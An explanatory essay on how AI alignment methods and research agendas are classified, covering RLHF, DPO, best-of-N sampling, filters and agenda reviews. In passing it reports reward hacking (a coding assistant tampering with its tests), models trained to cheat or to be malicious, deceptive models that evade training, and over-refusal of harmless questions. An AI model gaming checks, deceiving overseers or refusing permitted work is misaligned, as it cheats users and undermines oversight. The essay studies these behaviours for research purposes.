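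During RLHF, the model keeps producing new answers and the reward model scores them. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs of answers, which may come from another model. As training changes the model, those pairs can become less relevant to the mistakes it makes.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues write all the main methods as one kind of update. Each method takes some answers, finds the change to the model that would make each one more likely, and multiplies that change by a weight. A negative weight makes the answer less likely.

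| Method | Source of the answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Good answers collected beforehand | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | A fine-tuned model, before training starts | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Online rejection fine-tuning | The current model | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF | A recent copy of the model | How much better the answer is than expected, with a limit on large changes |
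| DPO | Stored pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the other, and largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly |

The two forms of rejection fine-tuning differ only in where the answers come from. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, the online form lets the model explore and keeps improving it late in training, when it has moved far from its starting point. Neither form uses the algorithms usually called reinforcement learning, so at least some of the advantage attributed to those algorithms may come from training on fresh answers.

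DPO can also use fresh answers. In iterative DPO, developers alternate between generating new pairs and training on them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues discuss this method alongside on-policy RLHF and put ordinary DPO in a separate chapter. This arrangement is sensible because it helps developers see which methods require them to keep generating and judging answers.

Their single formula is also so broad that even pretraining on internet text fits it, with a weight of 1 on every word fragment. If pretraining counts as a special case of a policy gradient (the basic update in reinforcement learning), calling DPO one too doesn't tell us much about DPO.

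An explicit reward model can easily score any number of new answers, but the language model may learn to exploit errors in those scores. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. The researchers then trained language models against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The scores agreed at first, but at high rewards the reward model used in training gave inflated scores. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

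DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implied reward comes from the same kind of limited comparisons. It also uses less memory, because it keeps only the policy and the reference policy loaded. RLHF with PPO adds a reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward to expect.

By 2025, the evidence was mixed. Naseem described a shift from RLHF towards more efficient methods without reinforcement learning, such as DPO. The same year, DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of reasoning in a model given no supervised examples of reasoning. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, from August 2026, describes preference training as moving from fixed opponents to self-play, in which the model keeps competing against other versions of itself. These developments suggest that fresh answers are valuable, but none of them is a controlled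 comparison of PPO and DPO on the same preferences, and DeepSeek-R1 learned from a different kind of reward.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with an automatic check. A program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against tests. DeepSeek-R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers to each prompt and each answer's reward is compared with the group average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with one correct answer out of four has an average reward of 0.25. The correct answer is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO then rescales these differences. Because it uses the group average as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need to train a separate value model, as PPO does.

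GRPO belongs with RLHF when methods are classified by algorithm. The KL-regularized objective still applies, with the reward r equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a correct answer are exp(1/β) times the odds under the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is right more than 99% of the time. But an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

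Sorting by source of feedback, however, separates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from methods in which a person or model compares answers. The name combines an algorithm with a source of feedback, but developers can separate the two. Rejection fine-tuning learns from the same checks by imitation, and a developer could also pair a correct answer with a wrong one and train with DPO.

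The method may not belong in a survey of alignment at all. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues give it three of their main chapters, and their new title, which replaces "alignment techniques" with "post-training", suits this material better. Passing a mathematics test shows skill, and Christiano's definition of alignment separates skill from whether a system is trying to help. The method still matters for alignment because a check can fail to capture what people want, as happened when the coding assistant learned to tamper with its faulty tests.

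### Preferences as a game

Both RLHF and DPO normally assume that each answer has a single score and that people tend to choose the higher-scoring answer. This assumption fails when preferences go in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit all three majorities. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged.

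*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* uses two-player games to define an aligned policy as a Nash equilibrium, one that no alternative can systematically beat. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a rival that always gives C will win about 62% of comparisons against it. A model that gives each answer a third of the time can't lose more than half its comparisons to any rival. This guarantee is modest, because whichever answer the model gives, two-thirds of the labellers would have preferred one of the others.

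The game-theoretic survey splits each of its three main challenges into two directions:

- Preference diversity covers general preferences, which a whole population broadly shares, and the conflicting preferences of different groups.
- Alignment priority covers interactions in which both sides act together and those in which one side moves first.
- Temporal dynamics covers systems that adapt to a changing environment and systems that evolve together.

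For general preferences, the survey separates methods that don't use games from those that use two-player games. IPO is in the first group because it trains a model against a fixed opponent, so a stronger opponent might still beat it. Self-play methods are in the second group. Some guarantee only that the average of all the policies during training approaches the equilibrium. Others guarantee this for the final policy, which is more useful to a developer who wants to release one model. For conflicting preferences, the survey adds games with many players, since people may misreport what they want to influence the model.

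Sorting methods by game also includes some that lists of training algorithms tend to miss. Adversarial training is classified under "alignment priority", as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Debate appears under "temporal dynamics", in a discussion of simulated societies, where readers may not expect it. The framework is strongest for preference learning. According to the survey, work on social interaction and long-term change has weaker formal guarantees.

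By its account, some earlier surveys covered alignment broadly, including objectives and governance, while others focused on language-model agents. A 2025 survey by Sun and colleagues linked games with language models, but mainly examined how each could help study the other. None of these surveys grouped post-training methods by the kind of game they involve.

### What the training categories leave out

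The 13 questions of Wang, Bi and colleagues cover how developers train a model but not what they train it to do. If one company collected preferences for honest answers and another for flattering ones, their methods could have identical rows in the table. Wang, Duan and colleagues similarly complained in 2024 that most work focused on methods and neglected which goal was most appropriate. They listed seven challenges for alignment and found that researchers were mainly working on two, accuracy and the amount of data and training needed. The other five included scalable oversight, interpretability and reward hacking.

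Those other problems have no obvious place in a scheme built around training algorithms. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, divides safety into data, model, prompt, alignment and scale, and puts scalable oversight, meaning oversight of very capable systems, under scale rather than alignment.

The usual categories also hide disagreement among the people who supply the feedback. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When 73% of choices favour one answer, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward gap of 1. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers that answer or 27% of people strongly object to it. If a survey records only "human feedback" and "pairwise comparisons", readers cannot distinguish these cases.

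The objective that RLHF and DPO share depends on how likely a model is to give each answer, not on why it gives that answer. It therefore can't distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one that gives the same answers in training.

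## Where is the line between training-time and inference-time methods?

RLHF and DPO change a model's weights, but developers can also change its answers without changing the weights. They can add instructions to the prompt, steer the model while it writes, or generate several answers and keep the best. Surveys usually call methods that change the weights training-time alignment and methods that don't inference-time alignment. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but it also defines alignment as a process of training models, which would exclude the inference-time method it proposes.

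The distinction between training-time and inference-time methods helps show who can apply a method and when it requires extra computation. It is a poor guide to how a model will behave, because training and sampling can lead to the same answers and many methods use both.

### Before, during and after decoding

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts inference-time methods by when they act relative to decoding.

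Pre-decoding methods change or screen the input. URIAL, for example, puts a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and three examples of good answers before the user's question, and the model answers in the style of the examples. Other methods rewrite the user's request or use a detector to catch malicious requests.

In-decoding methods intervene while the model generates text. SCANS, for example, uses activation steering to make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Other methods combine the word probabilities of two models, or search through partial answers and go back when one looks bad.

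Post-decoding methods check or correct what the model has written. RA-LLM deletes random parts of a request and checks how the model responds, since an attack often depends on exact wording. It is an odd example of post-decoding because it also alters the input.

Pan and colleagues tested these three on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared the three with SafeDecoding, their example of fine-tuning, on 456 harmful requests, 500 adversarial attacks and 753 harmless questions. They used a classifier to assess the safety of the responses and a keyword search to count refusals of the harmless questions.

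| Method | Group | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses to attacks | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | Pre-decoding | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | In-decoding | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | Post-decoding | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

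The methods did almost equally well on plain harmful requests, where the gap between 100% and 99.34% is three requests. The last column matters more, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two tests. SCANS refused about six harmless questions, while SafeDecoding refused about 410. URIAL did worst against attacks, which Pan and colleagues attribute to its having only three examples to generalize from.

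The experiment is weak evidence for the conclusion that training-free methods can match or exceed fine-tuning, because every method started from a model that had already had safety training, and only one method, SafeDecoding, represented fine-tuning. SafeDecoding is also a strange choice for that role, since its title describes it as "safety-aware decoding". The results do suggest that a training-free method can be a useful addition to a trained model.

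Pan and colleagues use "training-free" loosely enough to include Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct the first one's answers. *Amulet* (2025) puts methods that train a helper model in a separate category, "assisted inference", but describes them as essentially the same as training-time methods because they still can't keep up with changing personal preferences. By that standard, the line depends on whether anyone has to train something before the system can adapt, and which model they train matters little.

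### The same answers by two routes

In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest scorer. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N samples are the worse one, so it returns the better one with probability

1 − (1/2)^N

For N = 2, this is 75%. Suppose developers instead train the model with the KL-regularized objective from the previous section, using rewards of 1 and 0. Training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β). Odds of three to one require exp(1/β) = 3, so β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. At that value, the trained model also gives the better answer 75% of the time. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method the developers had used.

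With more than two answers, the match is usually only approximate, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. If three answers are equally likely, best-of-2 returns them 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 of the time, whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. With rewards of 0, 1 and 100, KL-regularized training at β = 0.91 would produce the third answer almost every time.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) nevertheless proves that the two methods become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In its experiments with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible answers, the KL divergence between the two results was at most 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, the divergence was larger but still below 0.5.

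Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far best-of-N moves a model's answers from those of the reference policy. The usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, let u be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer beats. If the model almost never gives the same answer twice, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary answers. Selecting the best of N multiplies the density at u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] = −1/N.

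In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. In the two-answer example, it gives 0.19 for N = 2, but the true value is 0.13. For N = 100, it gives about 3.6, but the true value can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers compare methods by how much reward they gain for a given KL divergence, so overstating the divergence makes best-of-N look less efficient than it is.

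### Cost, access and bad rewards

Training takes a lot of compute once, whereas best-of-N takes extra compute for every question. The model in the previous section was right 1% of the time. Training could in theory raise that above 99% with a single answer per question. Best-of-N would need 459 answers to each question for a 99% chance that at least one was right, and would then need a reliable way to find it. Best-of-N also has diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer beats an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, so going from four samples to nine raises the limit only from 80% to 90%.

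The delay can rule the method out. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) points out that best-of-N can't choose until it has complete answers, so a live voice assistant using it couldn't start speaking until the model finished generating.

Best-of-N also needs a reward, which usually means training a reward model. Most theory of inference-time alignment assumes a fairly accurate one is available. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, asked when one can be learned from data. In their setting, people mark which of several sampled answers to each prompt are acceptable, and a learner must then pick an acceptable answer from a new batch. If the model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ, a batch of (1/γ)·log(1/ε) answers will contain one with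 probability at least 1 − ε.

Whether the learner can find it depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. This is the largest number of pairs of answers for which the possible rewards allow every combination of winners, with exactly one acceptable answer in each pair. If we know that people accept either only answers under 100 words or only longer ones, the dimension is 1, because the winner of one pair determines the winner of every other. If people might accept any set of answers, the dimension is infinite.

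They prove that learning is possible if and only if the dimension is finite. They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the true reward is among those the learner considers, so the result doesn't establish how much data a real assistant would need. But it shows that leaving a model's weights unchanged does not remove the need to learn from human judgements.

Training-time and inference-time methods differ more obviously in the access they need to the model. Customers who can use a model only through its developer's interface can write prompts and sample answers even if they can't change the weights. But Pan and colleagues report that none of the in-decoding methods they cover works with closed models, because these methods need the model's internal activations or word probabilities. For these customers, it is more useful to classify methods by whether they need the model's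 internals than by whether they apply during training or inference.

A flawed reward model can lead both kinds of method to favor bad answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers wrongly get the highest score from the reward model. A single sampled answer will be one of these 1% of the time, but best-of-100 will select one 63% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem by using one reward model in place of human judgment and optimizing against a second one trained to imitate it. Reinforcement learning required a larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-N to have the same effect, but the relationship between the second reward model's score and the first's was similar for both methods.

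*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) examines how much to trust high reward scores when selecting an answer. A softer version of best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with weights proportional to exp(reward/λ), which approximates the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF. A more cautious rule makes the weights proportional to the reward itself. If λ is 0.1, the exponential rule gives an answer that scores 1 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, while the proportional rule gives it twice the weight.

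In their analysis, the exponential rule works better when high scores are rare, because a more cautious rule would waste most of the samples, and the proportional rule works better when many answers score near the maximum. Best-of-Tails uses the candidates' scores to estimate how common high scores are for each prompt, then adjusts the rule to match. Hsu and colleagues report that it did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

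Inference-time methods have an advantage here because a developer can set a different level of caution for each prompt, and can reduce N or replace the reward model as soon as they find a flaw. A developer who has already trained on the flawed reward will also have to repair the weights.

### Methods on both sides of the line

Developers can also move the work of best-of-N into training by teaching a model to imitate its own selected answers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) trains on the best and worst of each batch, and *BOND* (2024) moves the model towards the distribution that best-of-N would produce. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta used best-of-N answers to fine-tune Llama 2. In the two-answer example, a model that learned to imitate its best-of-2 answers perfectly would give the better one 75% of the time without extra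 sampling. Applying best-of-2 to this new model would raise this to about 94%, the same as best-of-4 with the original model.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round of this training can make the model at most as good as best-of-N sampling from the original. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) develops an alternative, which is to keep using best-of-N after training and train the model specifically for it. This can require quite different behaviour. Suppose each problem in a set can be solved by exactly one of two approaches, and the first works for 60% of the problems. A model that answers once should always try the first. With best-of-2 and a reliable checker, a model that tries each approach half the time will solve 75% of the problems, but it would solve only 50% with a single answer. Anyone who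 tested the trained model without the sampling would think that training had made it worse.

Alignment-aware decoding, the method of Berdoz and colleagues, depends on earlier training. It compares a model after DPO with the same model before DPO, and picks the next word whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Suppose DPO raised one word from 50% to 55% and another from 10% to 20%. Greedy decoding would pick the first word, but alignment-aware decoding would pick the second, provided it is likely enough to count as plausible. In experiments with four models and six datasets, its answers beat those from greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 60% to 99% of comparisons. Developers can also use its answers for further DPO training, which changes the weights again.

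Inoculation prompting uses a prompt during training and then removes it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that cheated by passing only the test shown in the problem. They added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for this kind of cheating. The idea is that the model learns to cheat only when asked. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, even though every training example cheated.

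They had similar success in three other settings, where the training data taught a misleading rule for rating reviews, excessive agreement with users, or abusive language. But the wording can matter a lot. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction against excessive agreement made it much less effective.

The unwanted behaviour may also remain after training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt telling it to be malicious and evil. The trained model still behaved badly under some harmless system prompts. Inoculation prompting counts as a training-time method because it changes the weights, but developers have to test many prompts at inference to tell whether it has worked.

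We can describe these methods more clearly by recording separately what changes in the main model, what else needs training, and how much compute each answer takes.

| Method | Changes the main model's weights | Other trained model | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | No | None | A longer prompt |
| Best-of-N | No | Usually a reward model | Generating and scoring N answers |
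| Aligner | No | A corrector | Rewriting the first answer |
| Imitating best-of-N | Yes | Usually a reward model, during training only | None |
| Training for best-of-N | Yes | Usually a reward model | Generating and scoring N answers |
| Alignment-aware decoding | Only through earlier DPO | The model from before DPO | Running both models |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | None | None |

### Pretraining as an alignment method

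"Training-time" covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Some surveys start with post-training, which is reasonable if pretraining leaves a model with many skills but no particular tendency to behave well or badly.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

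The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came mainly from articles. The researchers kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

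| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. It also worked on the textbook scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples had a smaller effect, which did not carry over to the textbook scenarios.

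All four models then went through the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the one trained on the aligned examples. However, the safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. Pretraining might therefore help less after post-training that targeted those behaviours. The model trained on the misaligned examples also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data.

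The other limitations are considerable. The models were small, the tests offered only two choices, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each kind of text. They didn't try reinforcement learning, which is now common in post-training. The added documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

Developers may not have to repeat pretraining to use the method. When the researchers gave a finished base model a short extra stage of training, half of it on aligned examples, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on aligned examples throughout. A survey limited to post-training would leave this method out, even though it changes the weights for the same purpose as RLHF and can be used immediately before it.

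### Are filters and monitors alignment methods?

Pan and colleagues count as alignment both detectors that screen prompts and filters that screen outputs. Afdideh and colleagues leave output filters out of their classification. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes classifiers and monitors as defences on top of an unsafe model, intended to prevent harm even if the model has weaknesses. DeepMind's researchers treat monitoring in much the same way.

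The disagreement is partly about what is supposed to be aligned. A company can say its product is aligned if a filter reliably stops harmful answers from reaching users, even though the model still produces them.

A survey that excludes filters because they leave the model unchanged would also have to exclude best-of-N, which leaves it unchanged too. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful. A perfect filter that rejects each harmful answer and has the model generate another will prevent users from seeing any. Best-of-3, with a reward model that always ranks harmful answers last, will show users a harmful answer only when all three are harmful, which happens 0.1% of the time. The two methods do nearly the same thing in nearly the same way, so it would be odd to call one alignment and the other a mere safeguard.

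It seems better to call both the filter and best-of-N sampling safeguards. Christiano defines alignment by what the model is trying to do, and neither method changes that. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without either safeguard. Training the model to imitate its best-of-N answers would at least put the better behaviour into the weights, but developers would still need other evidence to tell whether the model's aims had changed too.

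## How do reviews of research agendas sort the field?

Reviews of research agendas start with who is doing the work and what they hope to achieve, because many of their readers are deciding what to work on, whom to talk to or what to fund. A survey of methods, by contrast, can explain a technique such as best-of-N sampling without mentioning who uses it or why. Agenda reviews are better at explaining why a technique might matter, and they include theoretical work that doesn't involve training a model. They are worse at distinguishing training methods, and their categories change so often that it is hard to compare one year with the next.

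### Who is working on what, and why

In 2022, two alignment researchers complained that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment and why, so they spent about 75 hours writing one. It lists organisations, individual researchers and named projects in roughly alphabetical order. Most entries summarise the work, explain the motivation for it and give an opinion on whether it will help.

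Lists of methods usually leave out the motivation for the work. For example, the Alignment Research Center was working on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training a second model to report what a powerful AI believes. This is hard because a second model trained on people's labels may learn to report what a person would think is true instead. A survey of methods could classify this work under interpretability without explaining why it was being done. The overview adds that the work seemed to be part of a larger plan to build a minimal AI that could help with safety research, and that several other plans also needed some way to detect deception.

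Readers can also assess a plan step by step. One of the two writers had worked at Ought, a non-profit research lab that wanted AI developers to supervise a system's reasoning instead of only its results. The writer gave a 10% chance that systems supervised this way could compete with ordinarily trained ones, a 3% chance that they would then be substantially better aligned while just as capable, and a 1% chance that Ought would then build AGI or strongly influence whoever did. Multiplying these gives 0.003%. A commenter pointed out that every alignment agenda needs to influence whoever builds AGI. The objection is fair because the estimate can't be used to compare Ought with its rivals unless they are judged on the same condition.

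One review attributes much of the difference between approaches to disagreements about how difficult alignment is and how promising it is to have AI do the research. It places organisations on a chart with these two questions as its axes. Few surveys of methods could do this, because the axes describe what an organisation believes rather than how a method works.

Commenters complained that the overview neglected academic groups, and that DeepMind's alignment team of more than 20 people had a less detailed entry than a small group a few months old. The writers revised it, but part of the problem was harder to fix. One participant had spent about two hours on academic papers and found the work easy to summarize but the motives hard to work out. Another replied that the field should judge research by its technical content, because some work done for other reasons is more relevant to catastrophic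 risk than work intended to reduce it. If so, a review that depends on stated motives will tend to miss useful research.

### Three annual editions

Arb Research, a research consultancy, has published an annual index of active agendas since 2023. Arb calls the index shallow because its compilers are not specialists in most of the work and spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Arb had wanted the first edition to cover only alignment, but widened it to technical AGI safety because the narrower scope would have excluded most of the work it found, including evaluations and much of interpretability.

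| Edition | Links | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 200 | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory |
| 2024 | About 300 | Understand existing models; control the thing; safety by design; make AI solve it; theory |
| 2025 | About 800 | Labs; black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals |

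The growth in links is a poor measure of the field's growth. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to about 360. The compilers acknowledge that they searched harder, which probably accounts for most of the increase to 800.

A typical entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has a one-sentence summary, a "theory of change" (how the work is meant to make AI safer), the names of some researchers, an estimate of full-time staff, recent outputs, critiques and funding. RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO, which take up most of some academic surveys, share one entry called "iterative alignment", with an estimated staff of more than 1,000. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents and what it means to align them, has its own entry, with an estimated staff of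 three.

The compilers call iterative alignment a "non-agenda" and wrote its theory of change themselves. The theory assumes, among other things, that training produces no mesa-optimizers and that deceiving people is hard for models without practice. The compilers noted in 2023 that they hadn't seen any of the listed people or companies state this theory. It may still be a fair account of what would have to be true for RLHF to be enough for safety, but it doesn't show what those people and companies believe.

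One commenter urged the compilers not to publish the 2024 edition because its length might fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The compilers published it with a warning that activity is not the same as progress. They also doubted their categories, because much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous". This suggested to them that either their taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong structure.

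They kept the tree in 2025 but changed its main division from "understanding" versus "control" to "white-box" versus "black-box". The only reason they give is "shifts in the domain". They also moved evaluations out of "understanding" and into their own section because there were now so many. This may help explain the new division, since what remained under "understanding" was mostly interpretability, which is white-box work.

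The compilers also say that the newer agendas are less "charisma-based" and more about the type of solution. Several of the 2024 entries were named after a company or a pair of researchers, while more of the 2025 entries are named after methods, such as "debate" and "sparse coding" (the study of sparse autoencoders). This makes a topic easier to find, but it's a little harder to see which people share a plan.

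### Making the 2025 edition

The compilers first drafted a taxonomy from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and an initial set of papers. After collecting about 300 links by hand, they wrote software to gather more. It collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two alignment forums. With other people's reading lists added, this came to more than 3,000 links.

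A language model then discarded irrelevant links and assigned the rest to agendas. It made systematic omissions, so the compilers set it to filter cautiously and went through the remaining links by hand, reclassifying papers. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the final number of links as about 700 in one place and about 800 in another. The team divided about 70 agendas among its members, who split and merged many of them while writing. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the compilers then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

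They also tried having AI revise the taxonomy from the bottom up to fit the papers, and judged the results not very good. Automated clustering was no better. This may be partly because agendas are loosely defined. They say an agenda can be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Software that reads abstracts would have little evidence of the last, though studies of who cites whom might have more. These attempts used the models and tools of 2025, so the verdict may already be out of date.

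Checking by hand missed some errors. A commenter whose own group's work appeared under "neglected approaches" reported that the entry's three outputs had correct links but invented titles that plausibly combined themes from the group's research. The entry also listed a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter supplied the real titles and wondered how many other sections had the same problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) invites readers to report errors and promises corrections. Asked elsewhere in the comments how much AI had helped, the compilers replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and had described their specific uses of language models.

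The false titles were a nuisance, but anyone who followed the links would have found the right papers. The invented critique was worse because it could have misled readers into thinking someone had argued against the agenda when perhaps nobody had.

### Labels beside the tree

Since 2024, the compilers have given each agenda two sets of labels. The first set identifies the problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes its 13 problems from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) published in 2023, and describes them as core problems in one view of the field.

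Three problems have far more agendas than the rest. There are 29 for goals that misgeneralize in new situations, 26 for a superintelligence that can fool its human supervisors, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. No agenda addresses the worry that a plan good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe might be too complex for people to check. The tree has no branch for this problem, so it could not have revealed the gap.

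However, the counts are a poor measure of effort. An agenda with one researcher counts as much as one with hundreds, and splitting an agenda in two can add to the total without anyone doing more work. The labels are also guesses about which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The 2024 edition lists five for activation engineering (another name for activation steering), as many as for a far more ambitious programme to have AI systems prove that their actions are safe. The list of problems also doesn't fit every agenda. For iterative alignment, the 2024 edition says only that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing".

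The second set of labels comes from a three-by-three grid by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. One side records the general approach, such as engineering, behavioural or cognitive, and the other records how bad a situation the agenda prepares for. These labels can separate agendas that the tree puts under the same heading. In 2024, "control the thing" included both iterative alignment and control evaluations, in which researchers secretly replace a model with a deliberately misaligned one to see whether a company's precautions would catch it. Both involve engineering, but iterative alignment is labelled "optimistic" and control evaluations are labelled "worst-case". Someone who expects models to be deceptive would find the "worst-case" label much more useful than the shared heading.

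The labels can also link agendas in distant branches. In 2024, DeepMind's work on debate was under "make AI solve it" but shared the worst-case label with control evaluations. A single tree would have had to group these agendas either by technique or by their assumed level of trouble.

### Steering on both sides

Steering is a good test of the 2025 division because it changes a model's behaviour by changing its internal activations. If black-box work uses only inputs and outputs, steering should be white-box.

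*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) places steering under both black-box and white-box safety. Its "Inference-time" entry describes steering as manipulating a model's internal representations or word probabilities without changing the weights, yet the entry is under black-box safety. "Activation engineering" has a very similar description but is under white-box safety. Another white-box entry, "Pragmatic interpretability", lists steering as one of its tools.

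The duplication predates the black-box heading. The 2023 edition listed activation engineering under both understanding and control. The 2024 edition listed it only under control, but noted that it was as much a way of doing interpretability. Researchers use the technique both to find out what a direction in the activations means and to make a model behave better, so any classification that separates studying models from changing them will have trouble placing it.

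Both entries use steering, but there is good reason to separate them because they describe different plans. The black-box entry is labeled "engineering" and "average case", and its theory of change is nearly the same as that of iterative alignment, including the assumption that there are no mesa-optimizers. Pragmatic interpretability is labeled "cognitive" and aims to detect things like hidden goals, which the black-box plan more or less assumes do not exist.

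The heading is still misleading. The review describes black-box safety as understanding and controlling current behaviour, and white-box safety as interpretability, so it seems to divide the work by purpose. Unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or abilities from a model, is similarly listed under black-box, although its entry calls it a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches. Lie detectors of both kinds are under white-box. The review allows work to appear in several places and says that its white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". This matters little for browsing, but counting the white-box entries wouldn't show how much research requires access to a model's internals.

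### One researcher's map

In 2025, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley published a taxonomy of 31 topics in eight groups, each with a short definition and often some examples. It leaves out people and plans. RLHF and constitutional AI are under value learning, debate is under scalable oversight, and mechanistic interpretability is a topic of its own. The author warned that the taxonomy was probably biased towards the areas they knew best.

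Sorting by research area avoids the problem of motives, because a reader can tell that a paper is about privacy without knowing why its authors wrote it. The taxonomy therefore includes privacy, model theft and watermarking, which the annual reviews mostly omit. It also groups agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents should reason and decide, with formal verification.

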